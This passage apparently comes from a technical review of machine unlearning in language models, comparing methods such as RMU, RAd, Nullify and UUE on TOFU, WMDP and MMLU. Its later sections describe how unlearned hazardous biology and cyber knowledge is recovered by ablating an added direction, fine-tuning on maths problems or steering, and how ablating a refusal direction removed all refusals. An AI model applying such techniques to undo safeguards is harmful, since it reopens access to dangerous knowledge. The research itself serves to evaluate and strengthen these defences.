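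Turani and colleagues' gated steering came even closer to zero on PrivLeak, at −1.0. But the steered model answered almost no questions about the forget articles, scoring 0.7 out of 100, while the retrained model scored 33.1. That is too much forgetting if the aim is to match a model that never saw the articles.

### Separating the gate from the direction

Zhai and colleagues removed each of Nullify's two main components in turn, using forget05.

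| Version | Coefficient | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −2.0 | 0.965 | 0.622 |
| No projector | −0.3 | 0.270 | 0.360 |
| Random direction of the same length | −2.0 | 0.466 | 0.600 |

Without the projector, the ridge fit still maps forget questions to r, but nothing keeps its output at zero for retained questions. TOFU's questions about retained and forgotten authors have the same form, so both probably get high scores, and the method fails the same way steering every input does.

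The evidence for the direction is weaker. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the contrast with "I don't know" causes the forgetting, because using a random direction instead cut forget quality from 0.965 to 0.466. But 0.466 is still far above the 0.05 threshold, so the random version also passes the test. Small changes to the full method lower the score at least as much. Keeping 60% of the directions in the projector instead of 75% gave 0.394, and raising λ from 10 to 50 gave 0.466. Zhai and colleagues chose the best coefficient for each of these settings by its forget quality on the same questions, so 0.965 is probably inflated too.

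Work on RMU had already shown that moving activations far enough in a random direction can disrupt recall. Random directions also seem to disrupt recall in Nullify once the gate has picked out the right questions. The meaningful direction may matter more for what the model writes. On questions about forgotten authors, the full method produced fluent replies such as "This information is not provided in the given text."

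### Where the protection runs out

Nullify's correction only approximately vanishes on retained questions, even the sampled ones, although Zhai and colleagues describe it as vanishing by construction. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 entries, so keeping 75% of the directions leaves 1,024 protected. The retain set for forget05 has 3,800 questions, whose activations probably span many more than 1,024 directions. The projector removes most of each retained activation, but the remainder can still trigger a weak edit.

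The guarantee does not cover questions outside the sample. The utility score does not test the edit's effect on them very thoroughly either, because Zhai and colleagues build the projector from the same retain set that supplies a third of the score.

The gate must also recognise reworded forget questions. The original model gave the exact answer to 97.5% of plain questions and 47.8% of reworded ones. With Nullify, these rates fell to 25.3% and 21.8%, compared with 8.5% and 12.8% for a retrained model. Across six kinds of extraction prompt, such as role-play and partial answers, Nullify and the retrained model both leaked 9.5% on average. The equal averages are somewhat coincidental, because Nullify leaked more on four kinds and less on the other two. Ding and colleagues also found that forgetting only partly carried over to altered questions. Their Qwen model's accuracy fell from 67.2% to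 19.2% on the original forget questions, but only from 68.8% to 38.4% on versions with reworded text and altered images.

Whoever controls the software can switch off Nullify, as with any run-time edit, and Zhai and colleagues don't test it against attackers who can inspect or disable it. Turani and colleagues point out that their own method stores vectors derived from the forget data, so a company has to protect those vectors as well.

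### Opposite points instead of one direction

In November 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues published a related method, UUE, in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. It also projects its edit away from the activations on retained texts, but it gives each forget token its own target instead of pushing all the forget activations in one direction.

UUE inserts a matrix U, called an adapter, after the MLP in several middle layers. The adapter starts as the identity matrix, so at first it changes nothing. For a forget token whose MLP output is h, the method works as follows:

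1. Use gradient descent to find a small vector δ that makes the memorised answer more likely when added to h.
2. Set a = h + δ, which is a version of the activation that recalls the answer more strongly.
3. Use the opposite point, −a, as the target.

Wang and colleagues first considered simply pushing activations as far from a as possible. That loss has no lower bound, which is the same flaw that makes gradient ascent collapse. Aiming at −a gives a finite target, and the best change to the adapter, E, then has an exact solution. It minimises:

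‖(U + E)·H_f + A‖² + λ‖E‖²

The columns of A are the vectors a, and E must satisfy E = E·N, where N is a projector like Nullify's P.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, retained activations lie along (1, 0) and h = (3, 2). If δ = (0.2, 0.5), the target is (−3.2, −2.5). With λ = 1, the adapter's output for this token is (−1.96, −1.6), most of the way to the opposite point. A retained activation at (5, 0) still doesn't move.

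UUE and Nullify also choose the protected directions differently. Nullify always protects a fixed share, while UUE protects every direction whose eigenvalue is at least a threshold γ. This gives a bound on the total change to the sampled retain activations:

‖E·H_r‖ ≤ √γ · ‖E‖

With γ = 0.01, the change is at most a tenth of the size of E. This bound, like Nullify's guarantee, holds only for the texts in the sample. When Wang and colleagues used fewer Wikipedia passages in the retain set, utility stayed about the same after moderate cuts but declined after larger ones. Forgetting hardly changed, so a test of forgetting alone would not reveal that the retain sample was too small.

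A target of −a doesn't specify what the model should say, which makes its replies worse. When asked where an author it had been made to forget was born, one model answered, "I can't reliably the birthplace."

UUE passed TOFU's forget quality threshold in only one of four main settings, scoring 0.054 on forget01 with Phi-1.5B. On forget05, it scored below 0.000001 with both models. Nullify's reported score of 0.96 is far higher, but these results can't establish which method forgets better because the two comparisons can't have used equivalent set-ups. For NPO, an older method, on forget05 with Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues report a forget quality of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, while Zhai and colleagues report 0.79.

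One practical advantage of UUE over Nullify is that a developer could merge its adapter into the model's weights, leaving no separate component to delete. Wang and colleagues present the adapter as removable, but it multiplies the MLP's output directly, so multiplying it into the MLP's last matrix and storing only the result would leave the model's outputs the same. Nullify's correction can't be stored this way because it depends on the last token of the prompt and applies to all the earlier ones.

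## What the edits cost in general ability

RMU and RAd reduce WMDP accuracy to near chance on the 7-billion-parameter models that researchers have tested most, and they usually lower MMLU scores by a few points. How much that drop matters depends on how far the original score was above the roughly 25% a model would get by guessing.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction p of the questions and guesses the rest. With four options, its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/4, so with accuracy in percent:

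p = (accuracy − 25) / 75

An edit that lowers accuracy therefore removes this share of what the model knew:

share lost = (before − after) / (before − 25)

For Zephyr-7B trained using RAd with the truth vector:

WMDP: (54.4 − 28.2) / (54.4 − 25) = 26.2 / 29.4 = 89%

MMLU: (58.4 − 54.9) / (58.4 − 25) = 3.5 / 33.4 = 10%

On these assumptions, the share of questions the model could answer from knowledge fell from 39% to 4% on WMDP and from 45% to 40% on MMLU, which are relative losses of about 90% and 11%. RAb with the truth vector removed less of the hazardous knowledge (73%) and nearly twice as much of the general knowledge (19%).

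The correction is rough because a model with partial knowledge of a fact can often rule out one or two options. It also magnifies noise, since a two-point change on WMDP corresponds to about 7% of Zephyr-7B's hazardous knowledge.

Khoriaty and colleagues also subtract the 25% expected from guessing before comparing scores. They multiply the share of general knowledge kept by the share of hazardous knowledge removed to get an "alignment" score. On Gemma-2-2B, RMU scored 0.81 and their Refusal Clamp scored 0.82, although RMU lost nothing on their four MMLU subjects and Refusal Clamp lost 12% of its above-chance score. It is better to report the two shares separately, because the combined score doesn't show this difference.

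### Scores side by side

The table below adds one new method, SRMU, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*. SRMU modifies RMU's target vector. It compares the average activations on forget and retain texts, then makes the target largest in the entries that are relatively more active on forget texts. Each entry gets a random sign.

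Li and colleagues also compared CUT with three older methods. LLMU and SCRUB train on the model's outputs, while SSD shrinks weights that matter more for the forget texts than for the retain texts. The WMDP score is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores. The last two columns give the shares lost after correcting for chance, capped at 100%.

| Model | Method | Source | WMDP | MMLU | WMDP share lost | MMLU share lost |
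|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | Li and colleagues | 54.2 → 27.1 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 93% | 4% |
| | RMU | Chen and colleagues | 54.7 → 28.4 | 58.5 → 56.9 | 89% | 5% |
| | RMU | Dang and colleagues | 54.4 → 26.5 | 58.4 → 55.3 | 95% | 9% |
| | RMU | Wang and colleagues | 54.5 → 35.6 | 60.8 → 42.4 | 64% | 51% |
| | Adaptive RMU | Chen and colleagues | 54.7 → 26.0 | 58.5 → 55.0 | 97% | 10% |
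| | SRMU | Chen and colleagues | 54.7 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 57.1 | 93% | 4% |
| | RAd, random | Dang and colleagues | 54.4 → 25.6 | 58.4 → 55.9 | 98% | 7% |
| | RAd, truth | Dang and colleagues | 54.4 → 28.2 | 58.4 → 54.9 | 89% | 10% |
| | RAb, random | Dang and colleagues | 54.4 → 50.2 | 58.4 → 57.7 | 14% | 2% |
| | RAb, truth | Dang and colleagues | 54.4 → 32.9 | 58.4 → 52.0 | 73% | 19% |
| | UUE | Wang and colleagues | 54.5 → 35.4 | 60.8 → 48.7 | 65% | 34% |
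| | LLMU | Li and colleagues | 54.2 → 48.9 | 58.5 → 45.2 | 18% | 40% |
| | SCRUB | Li and colleagues | 54.2 → 41.8 | 58.5 → 53.7 | 42% | 14% |
| | SSD | Li and colleagues | 54.2 → 44.6 | 58.5 → 41.5 | 33% | 51% |
| | Gradient ascent | Wang and colleagues | 54.5 → 24.5 | 60.8 → 24.3 | 100% | 100% |
| | Gradient ascent with retain term | Wang and colleagues | 54.5 → 25.6 | 60.8 → 27.1 | 98% | 94% |
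| | NPO | Wang and colleagues | 54.5 → 41.2 | 60.8 → 44.0 | 45% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | RAd, random | Dang and colleagues | 55.7 → 25.5 | 59.6 → 53.6 | 98% | 17% |
| | RAd, truth | Dang and colleagues | 55.7 → 25.0 | 59.6 → 53.0 | 100% | 19% |
| | RAb, random | Dang and colleagues | 55.7 → 51.1 | 59.6 → 58.7 | 15% | 3% |
| | RAb, truth | Dang and colleagues | 55.7 → 29.7 | 59.6 → 50.2 | 85% | 27% |
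| Llama-3 8B | RAd, random | Dang and colleagues | 58.7 → 34.0 | 63.8 → 62.7 | 73% | 3% |
| | RMU | Wang and colleagues | 59.0 → 37.6 | 63.1 → 57.2 | 63% | 15% |
| | UUE | Wang and colleagues | 59.0 → 27.3 | 63.1 → 59.0 | 93% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RAd, five examples | Dang and colleagues | 64.4 → 41.6 | 71.8 → 58.7 | 58% | 28% |
| Yi-34B | CUT | Li and colleagues | 61.1 → 30.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 86% | 8% |
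| | RMU | Wang and colleagues | 62.5 → 40.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 60% | 4% |
| | UUE | Wang and colleagues | 62.5 → 36.3 | 72.6 → 71.0 | 70% | 3% |

The same method can reduce general ability by very different amounts in different experiments. RMU removed 5% of Zephyr-7B's general knowledge in one paper, 9% in another and 51% in a third. Wang and colleagues evidently ran MMLU differently, because their original model starts about two points higher. They also mention focusing on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which would make the average fall further if those subjects counted for more. But RMU also removed less hazardous knowledge in their experiment, which suggests that their settings suited it badly. UUE's better result on Zephyr-7B is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, RMU removed more hazardous knowledge than UUE did, while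 reducing general knowledge only about a seventh as much.

Settings matter just as much for output-loss training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent destroyed nearly all of Zephyr-7B's general knowledge even with a retain term. Dang and colleagues also used gradient ascent with a retain term, but it lowered MMLU by only four to six points, or 12–18% of the above-chance score. They had searched for the retain weights that gave the best WMDP and MMLU scores. Tuning on the same tests used to measure success makes the results look better than they would on new questions, but they tuned RAd the same way, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair. NPO and SimNPO lowered MMLU by 1 to 1.5 points less than RAd did.

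Small differences in the table mean very little. Dang and colleagues report nine RAd models of Zephyr-7B with fixed random vectors, one for each set of experiments. All nine scored between 25.1% and 26.8% on WMDP, but their MMLU scores ranged from 52.7% to 56.4%. SRMU's lead of 0.2 points over RMU is far smaller than that 3.7-point range.

### What raises the cost

Concept vectors lowered MMLU scores more than random vectors did when used as RAd targets. In Dang and colleagues' main runs on Zephyr-7B at layer 7, MMLU averaged 53.3% across the 15 runs with a concept vector and 55.1% across the nine with a random vector, drops of about 5.1 and 3.3 points from the unedited model. Average WMDP scores were almost the same, at 26.1% and 25.8%. Dang and colleagues report a drop of 2.5 to 3.5 points for RAd, which fits the random and truth vectors, but the vector for naming the language a person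 speaks lowered MMLU by 7.8 points.

Subtracting a direction reduces general ability more than adding one. In the clearest comparison, which uses the difference-in-means truth direction for both methods, addition (RAd) removed 87% of the hazardous knowledge and 11% of the general knowledge, while subtraction (RAb) removed 91% and 34%. RAb's lower retain weight may explain part of the difference, but Dang and colleagues searched over that weight too, so a higher one presumably kept RAb from removing enough hazardous knowledge.

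Another possible reason comes from the algebra. RAb's target is (I − c·r rᵀ)x₀, where x₀ is the output of the layer-7 MLP. Multiplying that MLP's last matrix by I − c·r rᵀ would produce the target exactly on every forget text, but it would also make the same edit on every other text. RAb's forget term therefore has an easy solution that applies regardless of topic, and only the retain term opposes it. The equivalent solution for RAd would require adding a constant to the MLP's output, but Zephyr-7B's MLPs have no bias to do this.

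Moving to deeper layers raises the cost of RAb but not of RAd:

| Layer of Zephyr-7B | Method | c | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | RAd, truth | 14 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| 15 | RAd, truth | 35 | 30.1 | 55.6 |
| 30 | RAd, truth | 2,600 | 32.0 | 57.2 |
| 7 | RAb, truth | 50 | 32.9 | 52.0 |
| 15 | RAb, truth | 210 | 32.3 | 40.1 |
| 30 | RAb, truth | 3,200 | 36.3 | 46.8 |
| 7 | RAb, random | 50 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
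| 15 | RAb, random | 210 | 49.1 | 54.2 |
| 30 | RAb, random | 3,200 | 25.7 | 30.9 |

The model lost 55% of its general knowledge when RAb was applied at layer 15 with the truth vector. Dang and colleagues suggest that deeper layers mix concepts together, so editing one disturbs others. That could explain why the truth vector did far more damage than the random one at layer 15, but not why the random vector did more damage at layer 30.

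The size of the shift is a simpler explanation for the result at layer 30. With a random direction and c = 3,200, RAb's target there is about 50 activation lengths from the original activation, compared with about 3.3 at layer 15 and 0.8 at layer 7.

At a single layer, a larger coefficient also lowers MMLU more, though MMLU starts to fall at a higher coefficient than WMDP does. In the random-vector RAb runs at layer 7, again assuming matching coefficients, WMDP fell steadily as c rose from 40 to 120, but MMLU was still about 58% at c = 68 and dropped to 53.8% only at c = 120. RAd shows no such trend over its narrower range of c, from 14 to 23. MMLU was 54.8% at c = 23, while it ranged from 51.4% to 55.1% across four language vectors that all used c = 17.

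The target's direction matters as well as its length. Chen and colleagues replaced SRMU's random signs with all positive or all negative ones, which doesn't change the target's length unless they also changed the coefficient. MMLU fell to 28.8% and 24.8%, compared with 57.1% for random signs. When they instead drew the entries between 0 and 1, as RMU does, MMLU was 56.7%. This is surprising, because RMU's vectors also point mostly along the direction whose entries are all equal. But their entries average only 1/2, so the target reaches about half as far along that direction. Perhaps the model tolerates a moderate shift along it but loses general ability under a larger one. They also tried a target of zero, which left WMDP at 53.9%. Pulling forget activations toward zero evidently isn't enough for unlearning, which supports the idea that RMU works by making them longer.

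Using RAd to induce side abilities may also reduce a model's general ability. Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.1 MMLU points with the vector for five worked examples and 9.0 with the step-by-step vector, which helped its maths much less. Dang and colleagues conclude that larger gains in reasoning come with larger losses in general ability.

In their other experiments, however, the vector for naming capitals had the largest gain and the smallest MMLU loss of the four simple-task vectors, on both Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B, the vector with the smallest gain had the largest loss. The damage in the Qwen2.5-7B runs therefore more likely came from the low retain weight than from the maths ability itself.

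### Losses close to the hazardous subjects

The MMLU average conceals heavy losses in the subjects nearest to WMDP. Li and colleagues give these scores for CUT:

| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
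| All of MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Virology accuracy fell to about chance in both models. Errors in many of MMLU's virology questions cannot explain a fall of nearly 30 points, because the same questions were used before and after the edits. If every subject counted equally, these four subjects would account for more than half of Zephyr-7B's total MMLU loss.

Yi-34B, the larger model, lost more than Zephyr-7B in the other three subjects. In computer security, it lost 64% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 34% for Zephyr-7B. College computer science has only 100 questions, so Zephyr-7B's loss there amounts to three answers, but Yi-34B's 15-point drop is harder to dismiss as noise. A model that knows more about a field has more to lose, and the Wikipedia articles used to preserve general ability do little to protect that knowledge.

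CUT also lowered WMDP chemistry scores slightly, by 3.7 points in Zephyr-7B and 4.2 in Yi-34B, even though Li and colleagues had left chemistry out of the training.

Unlearning harmless subjects can also damage related knowledge. Li and colleagues used CUT to unlearn whole areas of MMLU in Zephyr-7B and tested a neighbouring area each time. Unlearning international and professional law cut the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%, and unlearning economics cut the econometrics score from 45.6% to 36.8%. Unlearning physics lowered the mathematics score only from 34.6% to 33.5%, but that score was low to begin with.

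WMDP itself contains harmless knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. Gemma 2 9B, the model in that experiment, originally scored 58% on the cybersecurity test. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the others, its score would be:

(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%

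The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, starting from 44%, gives about 28%. A cybersecurity score of 25% therefore suggests that the model has forgotten some things it should have kept. The sample is small, so the 28% estimate is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues tried taking the retain texts from the same field, using ordinary biology and computing texts instead of Wikipedia, but this made both scores worse. RMU brought WMDP down only to 44.8%, while MMLU fell to 51.9%. The weaker forgetting makes sense because dangerous and ordinary biology share much of their vocabulary, with 21% to 28% of single words overlapping between the two sets. MMLU may have fallen because the retain texts no longer covered subjects such as history and law.

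SRMU did better, lowering WMDP to 37.7% with MMLU at 52.5%, but it still lost 18% of general knowledge while removing 57% of the hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues don't report separate scores for virology or computer security, so it is unclear whether retain texts from the same field protected those subjects as intended. Mixing the retain texts with Wikipedia articles would be a natural next experiment.

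### Damage that multiple choice misses

A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still be unable to write coherent text. Li and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies in conversation from 1 to 10. After unlearning with LLMU, Zephyr-7B scored 45.2% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, well above chance, but 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible score.

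SCRUB is an even better example, because the paper reports two results for it on Zephyr-7B, probably from different settings. In one, MMLU is 53.7% and MT-Bench is 7.09, close to the original model's 7.33. In the other, MMLU is less than two points lower, at 51.9%, but MT-Bench is only 1.43, and the model no longer works as an assistant.

CUT did much better, with MT-Bench scores of 7.20 for Zephyr-7B and 7.11 for Yi-34B, which started at 7.65. But MT-Bench questions cover everyday topics, where the edit should be weakest. Models trained with RMU often produce nonsense when asked about the forgotten material. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, asked an RMU-trained Llama-3.1-8B what a fictional author's father did for a living, and it replied with a jumble of unrelated words and numbers.

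MMLU doesn't detect changes in refusal either. After RAd made Llama-3 8B refuse every harmless request, the model's general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell by only 3%.

### Newer models

Nearly all these figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Dang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and named this as a limitation.

Limited evidence suggests that newer models are harder to edit. RAd, using a random vector, removed 98% of the hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023, but 73% from Llama-3 8B and only 14% from Qwen2.5-7B, which came out in 2024. The settings also differed for Qwen2.5-7B, so its age may not explain the smaller reduction. Ronchetti's closed-form edit removed about half of the cybersecurity knowledge from Granite-4.2-3B and an eighth from Gemma-3-4B.

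The largest recent model in these comparisons is Qwen3-32B, from 2025. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tests it alongside three smaller models and scores MMLU questions close to the forgotten material separately from the rest. It classes adaptive RMU on Qwen3-32B as a "no-op", meaning the training had barely any effect, though the researchers consider this case borderline. A small MMLU loss on a newer model may therefore mean only that the edit did very little.

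## Whether the knowledge is removed or hidden

An unlearned model that scores 25% on WMDP may no longer store the hazardous knowledge in its weights, which researchers call removal, or it may still store the knowledge but be unable to use it, which they call suppression. Run-time edits such as Nullify are suppression by design, since deleting the added code restores the knowledge. For methods that train the weights, researchers need an experiment to tell which has happened. The difference matters most if a developer releases the weights, because anyone can then alter the model and may recover suppressed knowledge.

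The ideal comparison, a model trained without the forget set, is rarely available for hazardous biology, so researchers usually look for signs that the knowledge is only hidden. They alter the unlearned model in a way that doesn't teach it the answers, then test it again. If its score rises, the answers were probably still in the weights.

Removing a single direction from the activations is a good test of whether knowledge was removed or hidden. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answer B to one question and D to the next. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because training on biology papers could teach the model the facts again. It is informative only if the training texts leave out most of the tested facts.

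A rise in the score is much stronger evidence than no rise, because if the score doesn't rise, the knowledge may be gone or the researchers may have chosen the wrong alteration.

### Cancelling the vector that RMU adds

RMU trains a model to add a large vector to its activations on hazardous text. In 2024, researchers tested the effect of removing that vector. They ran hazardous prompts through the original Zephyr-7B and the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released. The two models' activations matched closely until the layer that RMU targets, then diverged sharply, with the RMU model's activations becoming much longer. The researchers used the average difference between the models' activations to estimate the added vector, once for biology and once for cybersecurity, and then ablated both directions.

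The model mostly wrote coherent text again. It regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP biology and 45% on cybersecurity. Based on the scores in Li and colleagues' paper, that would raise biology accuracy from about 31% to 54%, compared with 64% before unlearning.

The ablation restored coherence more fully than knowledge. One prompt was a request for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a particular drug. The original model named one, while the RMU model generated "The" followed by many blank lines. After the ablation, the RMU model generated a fluent sentence stating that no such mutation was known.

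The researchers concluded that RMU works at two levels. At the shallow level, the added vector drowns out the rest of the activation, and ablating the vector reverses this. At the deeper level, some of the loss remains after ablation. They suggested that RMU changes what some MLP units write but not what activates them, so a unit that used to supply useful information about viruses may now write the random vector instead. Removing the vector wouldn't restore the unit's old contribution. Their attempts to check this directly were inconclusive.

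A member of the WMDP team replied that the paper had mostly addressed a different threat, in which a customer fine-tunes a company's model through an online service and the company applies unlearning before the customer can use the result. The customer never has the weights and so cannot ablate anything. The paper had acknowledged that RMU was vulnerable to people who do have the weights. The team member also questioned whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal.

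### Why RAd is easier to reverse

RMU's training target may also help explain why the recovery is incomplete. In the earlier example, the two forget tokens have original activations (2, 1) and (−1, 3), the random direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), and c = 10. RMU trains both activations toward (6, 8), which lies entirely along u. Ablating u from (6, 8) leaves (0, 0), so if training had reached its target, ablation would have recovered nothing. The large recovery in Zephyr-7B means that much of the original activation survived training. The accuracy that didn't return may reflect the part that training erased.

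RAd moves the same tokens to (8, 9) and (5, 11). Ablating u then leaves (0.8, −0.6) and (−2.08, 1.56), the same result as ablating u from the original activations. Only the component along u is lost, which is one dimension out of 4,096 in Zephyr-7B. Ablation should therefore undo RAd more completely than it undoes RMU.

Dang and colleagues' reported results for their own methods fit this prediction. They removed the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations and tested the models on WMDP biology, where the original model scored 63.9%.

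| Target vector | RAd, unlearned | RAd, direction removed | RAb, unlearned | RAb, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8 | 62.8 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Truth | 29.7 | 62.8 | 39.8 | 54.4 |
| Sentiment | 26.5 | 63.8 | 38.8 | 50.7 |
| Refusal | 26.2 | 62.5 | 48.3 | 60.6 |

With the truth vector, one RAd model rose from 29.7% back to 62.8%, recovering 97% of the gap between the unlearned and original models. The other three RAd models recovered at least 96%. On cybersecurity, all four recovered 84–90% of the gap, about twice the share that RMU recovered in 2024. This comparison is rough because the two teams estimated their directions from different prompts.

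Removing the direction also reversed much of the damage to general knowledge. The truth model's MMLU score rose from 54.9% to 57.6%, and the refusal model's rose from 51.7% to 58.1%, compared with 58.4% for the original model. RAd's damage to general ability therefore seems to come mostly from the added vector affecting other texts. If training had destroyed unrelated knowledge in the weights, removing one direction would not have restored it.

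RAb with the truth vector recovered only 61% of the gap in this way, but it may not have removed the rest of the knowledge. Brief fine-tuning on a handful of forget texts, which didn't contain most of the answers, brought the same model to 63.8%.

The RAd truth model had the opposite pattern, and the same fine-tuning left it at 25.3%. Dang and colleagues also tried the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate activation directly into the model's final scoring step, and found little hazardous knowledge in the RAd models at any layer. Removing one direction still restored nearly all of the knowledge, so someone who had run only these two tests might have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

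Dang and colleagues concede that RAd and RAb may only mask knowledge. They say they designed the methods to study side effects, not to make unlearning more robust.

### Six unlearned versions of Llama-3 8B

In August 2026, a replication extended the 2024 test to a different model and to methods that train on outputs. It used six existing versions of Llama-3 8B, each trained to forget WMDP biology with a different method. Four of the methods were RMU, NPO, GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain term) and IDK-AP, which trains a model to say "I don't know" about the forget set while preserving its other answers. The other two were RMU and NPO, each with an added penalty called ILU, which is meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

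The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology and, in brackets, the share of the gap recovered. The original model scored 73.2%. The last two columns come from a separate experiment, which fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Method | Unlearned | Direction removed | After maths training | MMLU before and after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 (57%) | 69.5 (92%) | 62.5 → 59.2 |
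| ILU-RMU | 34.3 | 57.9 (61%) | 57.8 (61%) | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 (64%) | 49.3 (48%) | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 (19%) | 40.4 (14%) | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | None confirmed | 54.1 (59%) | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | None confirmed | 44.3 (37%) | 54.7 → 57.1 |

RMU's 57% is fairly close to the 2024 result. Removing random directions recovered almost nothing, and removing the real one left MMLU scores unchanged, so the rise was specific to the hazardous questions.

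The 64% for NPO is more surprising, because NPO never trains activations toward a vector. But the NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so the higher score is hard to interpret. The figures for NPO and IDK-AP are also the best of 16 variants of the test, so they are probably a little too high.

IDK-AP recovered the least after maths training. It also recovered the least when a direction was removed, among the four models in which this had a confirmed effect. This may be because IDK-AP had removed more of the knowledge. But it had also lost far more general knowledge than RMU, scoring 47.3% on MMLU against RMU's 62.5%, so some of its lost biology knowledge may be part of a wider decline that no single direction could reverse.

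The replication also tested whether the models still had the knowledge but refused to reveal it. The test required a clean direction controlling refusal, which only ILU-RMU had. Ablating that direction cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but its WMDP score did not rise, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. In that model at least, forgetting and refusing seem to be separate mechanisms.

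In the other five, the direction had only a partial effect, the text was too broken to judge, or there were no refusals to remove. The last was true of IDK-AP, which refused none of the harmful requests, whereas the original Llama-3 8B refused 98%. Training the model to claim ignorance of biology had apparently removed its ordinary safety behaviour.

### How good are the recovered answers?

A higher WMDP score means only that the model more often gives the correct letter the highest probability. The replication therefore also examined the text that two of the models wrote for a sample of questions whose answers had changed after the intervention.

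| Answers sampled | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, recovered | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, recovered | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40–47% of the recovered answers came with sound reasoning, but even for questions the models had answered correctly all along, the figure was only 60–63%. The original Llama-3 8B contradicted itself about 7% of the time. Unlearning had evidently made both models worse at explaining anything in this area, including what they still knew.

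Lucky guesses account for some of the rest. Suppose again that a model knows some answers and guesses the others. With a score of 53.9%, the RMU model would know about 39% of the answers and guess another 15% correctly, so around 29% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. The reasoning behind those would probably be poor even if the model really knew the other answers. The samples were also small. Judging by the percentages, each group had about 30 answers, and with so few, the true figure for RMU could easily be 25% or 55%.

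Multiple-choice recovery is still good evidence of suppression. A model with no relevant information would rarely score above about 27% on the biology questions and could not reach 62.8% just by answering in a different format, so something in the weights must favour the correct options. But picking the correct option is easier than stating the fact unprompted, so these scores probably overstate how much usable knowledge has returned. The letter of a correct option is little help to someone who wants to misuse a model, because they need explanations and instructions.

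### Conflicting results from unrelated text

School maths problems contain no virology, so a model that gets better at WMDP after training on them must have had the knowledge already. This training recovered 92% of the gap for the RMU model, much more than removing a direction did. Most of the loss that remained after ablation in Llama-3 8B was therefore reversible. The "deeper" level of the 2024 analysis may consist largely of knowledge that deleting one direction doesn't recover, rather than knowledge that RMU destroyed.

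The other rows of the table are less clear. GradDiff's MMLU score rose from chance to 54.7% along with its WMDP score, which suggests that maths training repaired a model that had stopped working altogether. NPO-ILU still wrote incoherent text afterwards.

In two other experiments, training on Wikipedia text did not restore hazardous knowledge. Dang and colleagues found this in RAd and RAb models, although training on hazardous texts or on harmless texts from the same field often did restore it. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, also saw no recovery in Llama-3.1 8B after unlearning with either NPO or their own method. However, NPO had caused very little forgetting in their experiment, so there was little to recover.

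The type of training text may explain the disagreement. RAd's retain term already keeps the model from adding the vector when it processes Wikipedia articles, so more training on them should leave the units that add it unchanged. If the model does add the vector when it processes maths problems, training on those would weaken the vector, which would also bring back the hazardous knowledge.

This explanation is a guess, and the experiments also differ in model, method and amount of training. It fits less well with the result for Sondej and colleagues' method, whose retain set was not Wikipedia. That method may just be harder to reverse, though. Training a single RAd model on both kinds of text would be an easy way to test this explanation.

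### A direction that cannot contain the answers

The ablation experiments above found the direction by comparing the unlearned model with an original that knew the answers. A sceptic could object that the researchers put some of that knowledge back, although a single averaged vector can hold very little of it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that largely avoids this problem.

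Researchers translated the TOFU questions about fictional authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught the facts to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, and used DPO to make the models say "I don't know" about 1% of the authors. They then took another copy of each model that still knew all the facts and made it forget different authors. The average change in that copy's activations gave them a direction for unlearning in general, which they found without using the authors the first copy had forgotten. They then subtracted this direction from the first copy's activations.

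This steering recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Although the direction came from English questions alone, it also restored some answers in the other four languages. Random directions of the same length had a much weaker effect. DPO therefore seems to have taught the models a general shift toward not answering that has little to do with any particular author.

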